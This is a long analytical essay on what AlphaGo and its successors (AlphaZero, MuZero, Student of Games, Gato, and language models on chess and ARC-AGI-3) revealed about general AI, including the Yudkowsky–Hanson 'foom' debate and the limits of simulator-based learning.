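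Experts already knew all the techniques AlphaGo used, but had assumed they would not be enough for Go. They believed a program would have to play as people do, by breaking the board into separate fights, judging each one and combining the results. They thought someone would first have to invent a way for it to do this. AlphaGo won without such a method, and Russell concluded that "the techniques may be more powerful than we thought."

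Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, went further. She told Conn that if DeepMind could get this far by combining existing parts in the right way, it was possible that "fewer novel breakthroughs remain than previously believed to reach general AI."

When old techniques solve a problem, either the techniques were stronger than people thought or the problem was easier. If Go never required breaking the board into parts, the old techniques could be as weak as before on problems that do require this kind of decomposition. Russell had hoped Go would force researchers to work out how to do it, because he thought an AI acting in the real world would need something like it. AlphaGo showed that Go didn't require that breakthrough, but general AI may still require it.

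Krakovna said only that this was "possible", which is correct. Experts had said that Go required a new idea, and it didn't. That is a reason to trust such statements a little less.

### How much of the gain was hardware

Brundage wanted to know how much of AlphaGo's lead would remain in a fair comparison, because DeepMind had used far more computing power and people than its rivals, as well as a large collection of human games. He roughly estimated this from the team's own tests of AlphaGo on different combinations of CPUs (a computer's ordinary processors) and GPUs (graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly).

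| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 | 5 dan on an online Go server |
| AlphaGo, weakest hardware tested | 48 | 1 | Elo about 2,200 |
| AlphaGo, standard single machine | 48 | 8 | Elo 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, largest cluster | 1,920 | 280 | Elo well over 3,000 |

On the weakest hardware, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading commercial programs, and an experimental version of Zen might have matched it. AlphaGo still had a hardware advantage over Crazy Stone, which used somewhat fewer CPUs and no GPU. Brundage concluded that the hardware-adjusted gain was probably real but much smaller than the headline gap.

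This is compatible with Koch's statement that extra computing power improved AlphaGo only "marginally", because the two claims concern different ranges of computing power. Going from one GPU to eight added nearly 700 rating points, enough for the stronger version to win about 98% of games. Going from eight to a large cluster added about 250 more, if the rating of the version that beat Fan Hui is a fair guide.

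AlphaGo Zero, which came out after Brundage wrote, complicates the hardware explanation. It used a twelfth as many of Google's chips as the version that played Lee Sedol and still beat it, so better match hardware can't be why it won. But much of the computing had moved into training. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, which comes to more than a trillion simulations at about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move.

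Brundage also doubted that the result had come out of nowhere. Neural networks were already improving other Go programs. One or two people at Facebook had raised their program by two or three ranks in a few months, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. The widely repeated ten-year forecast came from individual experts such as Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, not from a careful survey. Michael Bowling, who had led a team that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Brundage allowed that progress had slowed after 2011 and that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend. He thought this was about what to expect when a rich company suddenly makes a serious attempt.

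All this made him "slightly" less impressed, but he didn't dismiss the result. If more hardware alone could take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, the range of human ability must be fairly narrow, and a program could pass through it quickly. He extended the hardware trend to the longer thinking times of the Seoul match and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvement to the program. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", while Lee was predicting his own victory by 5–0 or 4–1.

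### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about the future of AI since 2008, first on a blog and later in person. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2013 e-book, collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that within weeks or hours it becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson expected AI to grow through an economy of firms that trade with one another, so that no single system would get far ahead.

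This stemmed from a disagreement about what makes a system intelligent. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly design, which they called *architecture*, and that a small team with the right idea could leap ahead. Hanson thought it was mostly accumulated knowledge and a great many specialised parts. Yudkowsky likewise attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to a better brain design, while Hanson attributed it to our ability to build up knowledge through culture.

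Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo tested the assumptions behind foom, though it could not test foom directly because it did not redesign itself. He first made this argument in a post during the Seoul match, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He made it again in October 2017, after AlphaGo Zero. The argument has four premises.

AlphaGo's design was simple, and AlphaGo Zero's was simpler still. DeepMind's Atari program had learned dozens of games without any tweaking, and no market had appeared in which different firms sold players for different games. If Hanson were right, adapting AI to a new field should have taken many components from many companies.

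**AlphaGo Zero became stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo without using human knowledge of Go strategy.** Players had spent centuries working out standard openings and tactics, which experts taught to children from an early age. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he felt that events had confirmed this.

This premise has the most obvious weakness, because the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about it from their own experience and has to learn them from other people, as a general AI would. Yudkowsky had anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that humans also had the rules of Go and still needed centuries of learning, so his opponents would have to assume that the outside world holds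 facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that can do centuries of learning in three days. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false.

But the objection only requires that the facts lie outside the rules, not that they be hard to learn. Large language models have since learned an enormous amount from human writing, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right about how quickly a machine can absorb human knowledge but wrong to think AlphaGo Zero showed that this knowledge was unnecessary.

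**AlphaGo improved quickly.** It beat Lee Sedol five months after it beat Fan Hui. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from one person to overpopulated in five months. By DeepMind's ratings, the best version of AlphaGo in October 2017 was about 2,000 Elo points stronger than the best version in October 2015. Yudkowsky wrote that reality was more extreme than he was, and admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

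Brundage's trend lines weaken the claim that nobody could have predicted a win around 2016. They do less to show that people could have predicted what followed, when the program reached the level of the best humans and didn't slow down. Yudkowsky had expected this. Early in the Seoul match, he tweeted that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, because an AI should spend very little time at human level. The final score was lopsided, as he expected, but Lee's win in the fourth game surprised him. He added a note saying that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" and that people might be able to win occasional games against such a machine for longer than he had thought.

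**One laboratory pulled far ahead.** DeepMind did not buy parts from the companies that sold Go programs, and it used few of the refinements that had made the best open-source programs strong. It published its method, but in 2017 Yudkowsky suggested that others still couldn't easily copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's special chips and DeepMind's expertise. Brundage's figures make the chips and the size of the team look important. A lead that depends on chips and staff goes to whoever has the most money, so it gives less support to the idea that a small group could leap past everyone with one insight.

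Yudkowsky knew that AlphaGo lacked whatever makes humans so general. But he argued that Hanson expected progress to be slow, confined to one field at a time and dependent on a big market even after machines acquired it. If so, progress without it should have looked at least as slow and as dependent on a big market, but AlphaGo's progress seemed to be neither.

### Hanson's answer

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was comparing things of very different scope. A small team can sometimes leap ahead with a single product, and he readily believed that this happened with Go. Countries rarely leap ahead this way, because their abilities come from a huge number of products combined. A general AI would need abilities about as broad as a country's, so he saw no reason to expect it to develop like a Go program.

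After AlphaGo Zero, he argued that computer science already had simple, general tools that far outperform people, such as the methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more. But in his experience of software, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is the hard part. One capable system that relies mainly on one simple tool is therefore weak evidence about how complex a broad system has to be.

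In 2019 he expanded on this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He conceded that AlphaGo was "a lump", meaning an unusually large advance by one team, but said that computing had seen lumps like it for 70 years. He also thought that experienced researchers were less easily impressed because they could list the assumptions that had made AlphaGo's problem easier.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AlphaGo Zero settled the debate, which was never really about whether a simple design can master one narrow task. It is a weaker reason to ignore the result. Yudkowsky's examples included Atari as well as Go, and if simple designs keep replacing complicated ones in one field after another, the pattern eventually starts to count against Hanson's view, even though each case is narrow.

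### What would have changed their minds

A participant in the 2017 discussion suggested that the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be AI systems becoming steadily more capable over the years without becoming more complex, and Hanson agreed that this was the right kind of evidence. He told AI Impacts that he would also be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or by proof that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important architectural feature.

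Brundage said before the match that a win over Lee should raise people's confidence that these methods would keep improving with more hardware and data, and that a loss might mean the methods were less suited to some kinds of thinking. He said success through self-play alone, or superhuman results in other games, should also raise estimates of how general the methods were. AlphaGo beat Lee, and both of the other results had come by the end of 2017, when AlphaZero beat the leading chess program, Stockfish.

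AlphaZero's win over Stockfish raised the hardware question again. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power. If each doubling of speed is worth 20 Elo points, that advantage comes to about 240 points, and Stockfish on equivalent hardware might have gained as much as AlphaZero's whole margin of victory. The calculation is crude, since it treats very different kinds of chips as interchangeable, but it shows that beating the best existing program doesn't necessarily mean having a better method.

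Yudkowsky didn't say in either post what results would make him give up his view, but his argument implies some. If AI companies had begun trading specialised parts, or if each Atari game had needed its own experts, he would have had to count that as evidence for Hanson's view.

### How they have judged the dispute since

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has conceded. In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, who expects AI progress to be more gradual, Yudkowsky claimed that events had matched his views better than Hanson's, and that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had surprised people who thought like Hanson. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated DeepMind's lead over the rest of the field and challenged him to bet on almost anything in the near future.

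In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) responded to people who thought recent AI should have changed his mind about foom. He granted that simple designs trained on very large datasets had done impressively well on a wide range of tasks, and that architecture had a "substantial influence" on performance, but he did not think this influence was clearly greater than in earlier AI. He also noted that these systems did almost nothing to improve themselves and that the best was not much better than the second and third best. He therefore saw no reason to think foom was more likely. In March 2023, after ChatGPT, he still called it possible but "crazy far" from prior experience.

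A 2023 review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, tried to score the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013, and gave Hanson a slight edge. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand, which Hanson had found promising. But Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements would spread easily from one to another. He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the following decade of progress relied on enormous increases in hardware.

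Commenters disputed several of these calls. One thought Hanson deserved the point on whether human knowledge matters. This commenter argued that the systems causing the excitement in 2023 learned mostly by imitating people, and that game-playing programs like AlphaGo had so far been the exception. The reviewer's main complaint was that clear predictions were painful to find in 700 pages of debate.

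## Whether the limit lay in the program or in the learning method

The trained AlphaGo program could only ever play Go, but people could still test whether the same learning method would work on anything else. Loukides and Lorica had guessed that the method could probably master chess, and in December 2017 DeepMind reported that it had.

### One algorithm, three networks

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran AlphaZero, a slightly simplified version of AlphaGo Zero, on Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero estimated the expected result of a game instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. It also dropped the assumption that rotated positions are equivalent, which holds in Go but not in chess. The team used the same learning settings for all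 three games, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to each game's typical number of legal moves.

Chess was a fair test because the network design suited Go better than chess. In Go, the rules depend on neighbouring points and work the same way anywhere on the board. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn's options depend on which row it stands in.

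The method now covered three games, but each game had its own training run, which started from random weights and produced a separate network. Each network was as narrow as AlphaGo and could not have played the other games, because its inputs and outputs were built for its own. The chess network took in 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers and gave probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network took in 17 grids of 19 × 19 and gave probabilities for 362.

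| Game | Opponent | Training time | Wins–draws–losses for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 9 hours | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 12 hours | 90–2–8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 34 hours | 60–0–40 |

AlphaZero is best known for overtaking Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, during which 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) generated games. One chip would have needed about five years to generate the games for the full nine-hour run. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn the knowledge it needed automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

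### The complaints about the Stockfish match

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results of its match against AlphaZero "not particularly meaningful", in a statement that Pineta reposted on the Lichess forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Each program had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into helping it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them. ChessBase described outrage that Stockfish had only 32 megabytes of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, though Silver and colleagues reported one gigabyte. A participant in the forum thread *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs* thought the time-control complaint was silly after a 28–0 score.

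DeepMind ran a longer match for the final paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each game now allowed three hours plus 15 seconds per move. Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. AlphaZero also won matches in which the two sides had unequal thinking time, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, and its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. Since DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero, we can't tell exactly how much the original conditions had helped it, but the drop suggests that Romstad was right to distrust the margin.

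But the margin matters little to the question of generality. Even if AlphaZero had narrowly lost to Stockfish, it would have shown that a method built for Go could learn superhuman chess without a chess expert's help. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

### What DeepMind built in

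DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was overstated. He wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero, so nearly everything would come from experience. AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate, because its programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board, and had chosen a type of network that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears.

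Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's Atari system was closer to a blank slate, since it had neither the rules of the game nor a tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed and not reported the result, but he had no evidence for this. Brundage had asked for the same experiment in 2016.

Nobody disputed what AlphaZero received, because Silver and colleagues had listed it, including the rules. The rules also don't seem like much of a concession, since people learning chess get them too. The tree search is a better example for Marcus, because nobody thinks humans are born with one. But the same search worked for all three games, so building it in did not tie the method to any one of them.

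AlphaZero's success suggested that its machinery would work for two-player games with fixed rules, no chance and no hidden information. More importantly, Marcus expected it to work less well the further a problem was from such games. He also noted that a person can play Go on a board of a different size, try to lose on purpose or pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game. AlphaZero would need retraining to do the first two and a programmer's help to do the third. There was also no evidence that learning one game helped it with another.

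He also predicted that different kinds of problems would need different built-in machinery, and that even a system that played just Atari and board games would probably need more of it than either system had. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero played both with one algorithm, though it kept the tree search.

### Hidden cards

Hiltzik had wanted to see a computer win at poker, and AlphaZero's search is unsuited to that game. The best move in Go depends only on the board, but in poker it also depends on what the opponent can infer from how you bet. A player who always bets the same way with strong cards reveals that the cards are strong.

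*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with one that handles games both with and without hidden information. The new search tracks what all players can see and the probability of each hand they might hold. It improves its strategy by calculating *regret*, which is how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. Suppose a program plays scissors against rock. It scores −1, while rock would have scored 0 and paper +1, so its regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. Next time it plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. Over many rounds of self-play, the average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

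The system learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive who is usually out of sight. It played chess better than Stockfish 8 did with four processor threads and one second per move. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, by an average of 0.7 chips a hand, with starting stacks of 20,000. It won 55% of its Scotland Yard games against the best existing program.

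Student of Games won only two of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, which puts it roughly 900 Elo points behind. Schmid and colleagues suggested that it was weaker because it was more general, as AlphaZero's search is more efficient in games where nothing is hidden. They also needed a shortcut specific to poker, which cut about 20,000 possible actions to four or five.

Student of Games therefore extended the method well beyond the class of games that Marcus thought AlphaZero's success covered, though with a different search. It was still trained separately for each game.

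### One network for hundreds of tasks

Using one network design for many tasks differs from using one set of weights for them. Reed, Żołna and colleagues stressed this difference in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which introduced Gato, a DeepMind system that used the same weights for 604 tasks. Gato played Atari games, captioned images, chatted, and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Its training tasks included neither chess nor Go.

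Gato turned everything into one long sequence of *tokens*, numbers that stand for small pieces of data such as part of a word, a patch of an image or a button press. It learned to predict the next token from the earlier ones, by minimising

loss = − sum of m × log p(next token | earlier tokens)

The factor m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato learned to predict text and actions but not what it would see next. To play an Atari game, it took in the screen, predicted a button press, received the next screen and repeated the process.

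Gato learned by imitation, as language models do, which is very different from self-play. Most of its training data came from specialist programs that had already learned the individual tasks by reinforcement learning. Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44.

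Poggio had said that gluing narrow programs together wouldn't produce general intelligence. Gato was a single network that learned all its tasks, so it wasn't glued together in that sense, but the evidence that its abilities helped one another was mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data and then gave a smaller version of Gato a few examples of each. Earlier training on other control tasks helped it balance a pole on a cart. Training on text and images alone didn't help with that task, and it made the results worse on a robot assembly task. On Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did best. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, the full Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on demonstrations of that task. Gato had already learned to stack red on blue, so this shows transfer between two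 very similar tasks.

### Language models at the chessboard

General language models now cover far more tasks than Gato did, so they are a better test of what one trained system can do. They are still much weaker at chess than specialised engines.

In August 2025, Google and its competition site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play one another. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition. According to Chessdom, the models received the game as text, could not use tools and got no help in checking that their moves were legal. A launch post quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* described their play as "not very well atm". Early in 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a game of deception played in conversation, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings. These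 rankings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how the models would do against a poker program like Slumbot. At the launch, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had also promised Go, but the 2026 expansion did not include it.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings for several kinds of chess player. The table adds the best result from *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), in which AI coding agents wrote chess engines. The ratings come from different scales, so only large differences between them are informative.

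| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Search, with a neural network to judge positions | 3,652 (computer rating list) |
| Leela Chess Zero | Search and a network, modelled on AlphaZero | 3,444 (computer rating list) |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | A network trained only on chess, without search | 2,895 (Lichess blitz) |
| Best engine by AI coding agents | A chess program written by the agents | About 2,100 |
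| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | A general language model that outputs only the move | About 1,700 (estimate) |

More recent language models still play chess worse than the best specialized programs. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), each model played 32 full games against eight engines of different strengths, with the general models set to high reasoning effort. QUEEN, a language model built for chess, finished more than 600 points above OpenAI's Sol and more than 450 above Google's Gemini, but it was weaker than the chess engine Leela.

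Littman's premise that streamlined machines win at well-defined tasks therefore still holds at chess, ten years later. But people used one general ability to make both the handaxe and the hoe, and language models working as coding agents can now make some specialised tools too. The agents' best chess engine was about as good as a competent engine written by a person for club-level play. It was much weaker than Stockfish, although the people running the sessions stopped when progress levelled off and had not pushed the agents towards grandmaster strength.

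### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests the ability Marcus complained that AlphaZero lacked, which is learning the rules of a new game. It consists of small visual games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal by trial and error. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition. No specialist engine exists for comparison, and AlphaZero could not start playing these games because it needs someone to program the rules.

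The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares this ratio for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that solves a level in 40 actions when the human baseline is 20 therefore scores only 25% on that level. Level scores can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more.

Results also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

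| System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first and third rows come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which pointed out that many people, including its own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, which still show a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the official harness was lowering Sol's scores. In one game, Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

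Vision may explain some of the earlier failures too. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close as possible to the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished all five, and the paper found no human advantage in efficiency on the text versions, though humans had one on the originals.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did this partly by writing down the rules it found as compact logical statements. Much smaller systems are well behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes one that scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where entrants had nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet connection.

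On this test, at least, a general system can now do what Marcus said AlphaZero could not. Astra's reliance on its harness does not change this, because the harness preserves notes and reasoning but contains no solutions to the games. AlphaGo's policy network was also far weaker without the search around it, and nobody concluded from this that AlphaGo couldn't really play Go.

### Where the breadth came from

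Brundage had distinguished general approaches to building narrow systems from a general approach to building general ones. AlphaZero and Student of Games were advances of the first kind, since each extension of the method produced another program for one game. Systems that do many things with the same weights came mainly from a different line of research, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of data in a huge dataset, mostly text written by people.

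It is hard to say exactly how much of language models' ability comes from text. AI companies also train them with reinforcement learning, which may account for much of Astra's skill at unfamiliar games. But the models learn from text first, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could already play reasonable chess just by predicting the next move. No program that learned only from board-game self-play has shown similar breadth.

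This supports part of what the dismissers said. Making AlphaGo better at Go would not have led to a system that could read or write. LeCun's view holds up especially well, because predicting text is close to the unsupervised learning he called the cake. Etzioni was too pessimistic when he said AlphaGo's technique was not broadly applicable, since DeepMind needed few changes to use it for chess and shogi. Poggio, Loukides and Lorica were right that combining separate programs was a poor route to general AI, but language models acquired many abilities in a single network.

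The result is also mixed for people who thought AlphaGo was important. Koch's suggestion that self-play might be at the heart of any intelligent system looks weak, because the most general systems got most of their breadth from human writing. Nielsen's argument has held up better, because language models are a much broader example of neural networks learning things that people can't write down as rules.

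## Whether the method depended on a perfect simulator

AlphaZero still needed the exact rules of each game, both to look ahead and to practise. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought this requirement limited where the method could be used. Two weeks after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, he said in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017) that few real-world tasks allow "unlimited self-play with a perfect simulator". His objection is about the learning method, so mastering more board games doesn't answer it.

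Several researchers made related points in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Chelsea Finn, a doctoral student at Berkeley who used AI to control robot arms, said all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator can teach a robot arm basic physics, but it misses details of how surfaces behave in contact, so learning to screw on a bottle cap takes practice with real bottles. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, because "games are a very, very unusual thing." Noam Brown, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, objected instead that most strategic situations in the real world involve hidden information, and that most AI researchers had neglected this.

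Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, agreed with much of this. In December 2018 he said board games were "quite easy in some ways" because it is so clear what position follows from each move, according to Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*. He thought the real world was much trickier.

### What made Go convenient

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, an essay from early 2018, has the fullest list of Go's advantages. It claimed that Go has "every property that makes a learning task easy" and that the only hard thing about it is the huge number of possible moves. The table explains the properties that matter most here and, for each one, gives a task that lacks it.

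| Property | What it means in Go | A task without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A move in a given position always has the same result | Backgammon, which uses dice |
| Discrete | A player chooses from a finite list of moves | Steering a car, where the wheel can turn to any angle |
| Fully observed | Both players see the whole board | Poker |
| Known rules | A programmer can write down what every move does | Driving near cyclists, who may do anything |
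| Cheap to simulate | A computer can play millions of games in days | Surgery |
| Clear score | The rules determine who won | Driving well, which means weighing speed against safety |

The essay also called Go "single-agent", which is a strange description of a game for two players.

Fixed rules and the absence of chance make an exact simulator possible. Because the simulator takes little computing to run, a program can practise in it millions of times, and the clear score lets the program learn from each game. A task can lack one of these properties and have the others, so researchers could test each part of the objection separately. The essay itself said AlphaGo Zero's techniques could "probably" get far beyond Go, though it described the video game Dota 2 as far out of reach at the time.

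### How small errors grow

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that there is a "huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned one, especially when the reality is complex. The difference grows with each step of looking ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all of k steps right with probability p^k.

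| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1 (the rules of Go) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that is 99% accurate sounds excellent, but it gets a 50-step lookahead entirely right only about three times in five.

Search adds a second problem. It picks the move with the best predicted result, so it can choose a bad move that the model has overrated. Suppose a position offers 20 losing moves, and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting a win for each one. The chance that at least one looks like a win is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A perfect simulator never makes this kind of mistake, though AlphaGo's value network could still misjudge the position at the end of a sequence of moves.

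The first calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because many errors don't affect the decision. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) illustrated this with a robot looking for a way out of a building. Programs at the time struggled to predict video more than a few frames ahead, and planning by predicting video would mean estimating the likelihood of every possible frame at each of hundreds of steps. But the robot doesn't need to predict the colour of the bathroom tiles to decide whether to enter the bathroom. A more abstract model, which predicts only the kinds of things that can happen, makes the problem much easier.

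### A planner that learned its own model

DeepMind's MuZero used this idea. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described a program that plans with a *learned model*, an approximation of how the world responds to actions that the program acquires from experience. It has three parts:

hidden state = representation(what the program has seen)

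next hidden state, reward = dynamics(hidden state, action)

move probabilities, value = prediction(hidden state)

The first part turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored, where AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game. The third, like AlphaGo Zero's network, suggests moves and estimates the result. The tree search then runs entirely on hidden states.

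Nothing requires a hidden state to describe the actual board. Training replays stretches of real games, runs the model forward five steps along the moves the program actually made, and adds up the errors:

loss = sum over the steps of (reward error + value error + move-probability error) + a small penalty on large weights

The model therefore needs to be accurate only about what the search uses. If the colour of the tiles never affects the score, the model can leave it out.

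MuZero still receives the legal moves for the current position, but not for the later positions in its search. It doesn't need them there because its network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same result from there on.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, where earlier planning programs had done badly, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. It beat the previous best program, which did no planning, on 42 of the 57 games.

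Another experiment bears on Bengio's point. The team trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and then gave it more time, so that it had to rely on its learned model in much larger searches. At Go, it kept up with AlphaZero, which used an exact simulator. DeepMind's announcement of the final version, *MuZero* by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), reported a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points between 0.1 and 50 seconds per move, almost the same as with the real rules. On Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there, Schrittwieser and colleagues thought. The experiment refutes the idea that a learned model can't support deep search, but it also fits Bengio's warning that the gap matters more in a complicated world, and a kitchen is far more complicated than an Atari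 game.

MuZero still depended on a simulator more than the phrase "without rules" suggests. Its search no longer needed one, but its training did, because an exact program of each game produced every position it learned from. On Atari it used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data took 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was 731%, roughly a third of the first version's. The model also allowed only one result for each action, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

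### Hidden information and fast games

Poker programs had already dealt with hidden information. In January 2017 Libratus, which Brown built with his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, played four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em for 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead, according to Quanta Magazine. Although a poker program can't see its opponent's cards during a match, it can still have a perfect simulator, because the rules are fully known and it can practise with any combination of cards.

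Video games came next. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for control of a map. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in matches that restricted the choice of characters. In StarCraft II, players build armies and see only the areas where they have soldiers or buildings, and a game can last thousands of moves. Quanta Magazine reported in 2018 that AI still could not beat top StarCraft players. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. AlphaStar started by imitating human games, as the first AlphaGo did.

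Neither program looked ahead with a tree search, so the developers needed another way to find good actions. Jang described one approach on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which developers freeze one opponent and train a specialist program by trial and error to beat it. They do the same for many other opponents, then train a single player to imitate whichever specialist suits the opponent it faces. The player learns from the specialists' actions, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the better moves its search found.

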